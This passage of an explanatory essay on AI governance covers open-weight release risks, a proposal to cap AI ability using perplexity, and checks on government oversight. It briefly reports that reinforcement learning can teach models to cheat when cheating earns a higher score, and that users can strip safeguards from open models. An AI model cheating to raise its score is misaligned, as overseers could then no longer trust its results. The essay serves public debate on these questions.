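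Publishing a model's parameters would spread power further, but the release would be permanent. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House scheme that reviews some closed models for such risks but reportedly does not cover open ones.

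### Limits on how capable AI may become

In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This could make AI safer. It could also let rivals a few months behind catch up while the leader waited, but only if the limits covered unreleased models.

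The limits need a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the word that comes next a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. When the chances vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean. It is attractive because a company can calculate it exactly, without writing new exams as models improve.

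Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure within days and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies also train models by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. That can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more of this training, which particularly worries some of the researchers Mills spoke to because it teaches models to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. Kaplan also thought companies could easily game the measure, for example by training a model to predict ordinary text slightly worse while keeping its other skills.

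Competition law also generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so AI companies might need the government's permission to do it for safety. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei, however, thinks a pause would be unworkable and would risk letting authoritarian states build such AI first.

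### When the government is the check

Most of these safeguards give a government more power over AI companies. 80,000 Hours warns that such oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. An official who can block an unsafe model can also block a safe one until its developer agrees to help with surveillance. An evaluator who works inside a company could learn enough to take control of its systems. This objection is strong if, as nonplus's estimates suggest, heads of government are more likely than companies to seize power.

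By law, no more than three of the FTC's five members can belong to the same party, which is meant to keep it from serving one side. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members. The commission's demands may still be justified, but an inquiry by an agency that answers mainly to the president checks the companies more than it checks him.

Governments can reduce this danger by dividing the powers. For instance, an agency might be able to block a model for 60 days but need a court's approval to block it for longer, while auditors working for Congress could see the evidence and both parties could call witnesses. Other safeguards give officials no new way to command AI systems, so they are less useful to a would-be ruler. Publishing what a model can do and what rules its developer trained it to follow helps people detect a plot, and protecting employees who report abuses makes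 a plot harder to hide. However, protecting employees would not help in a company or ministry that had replaced all its staff with AI.
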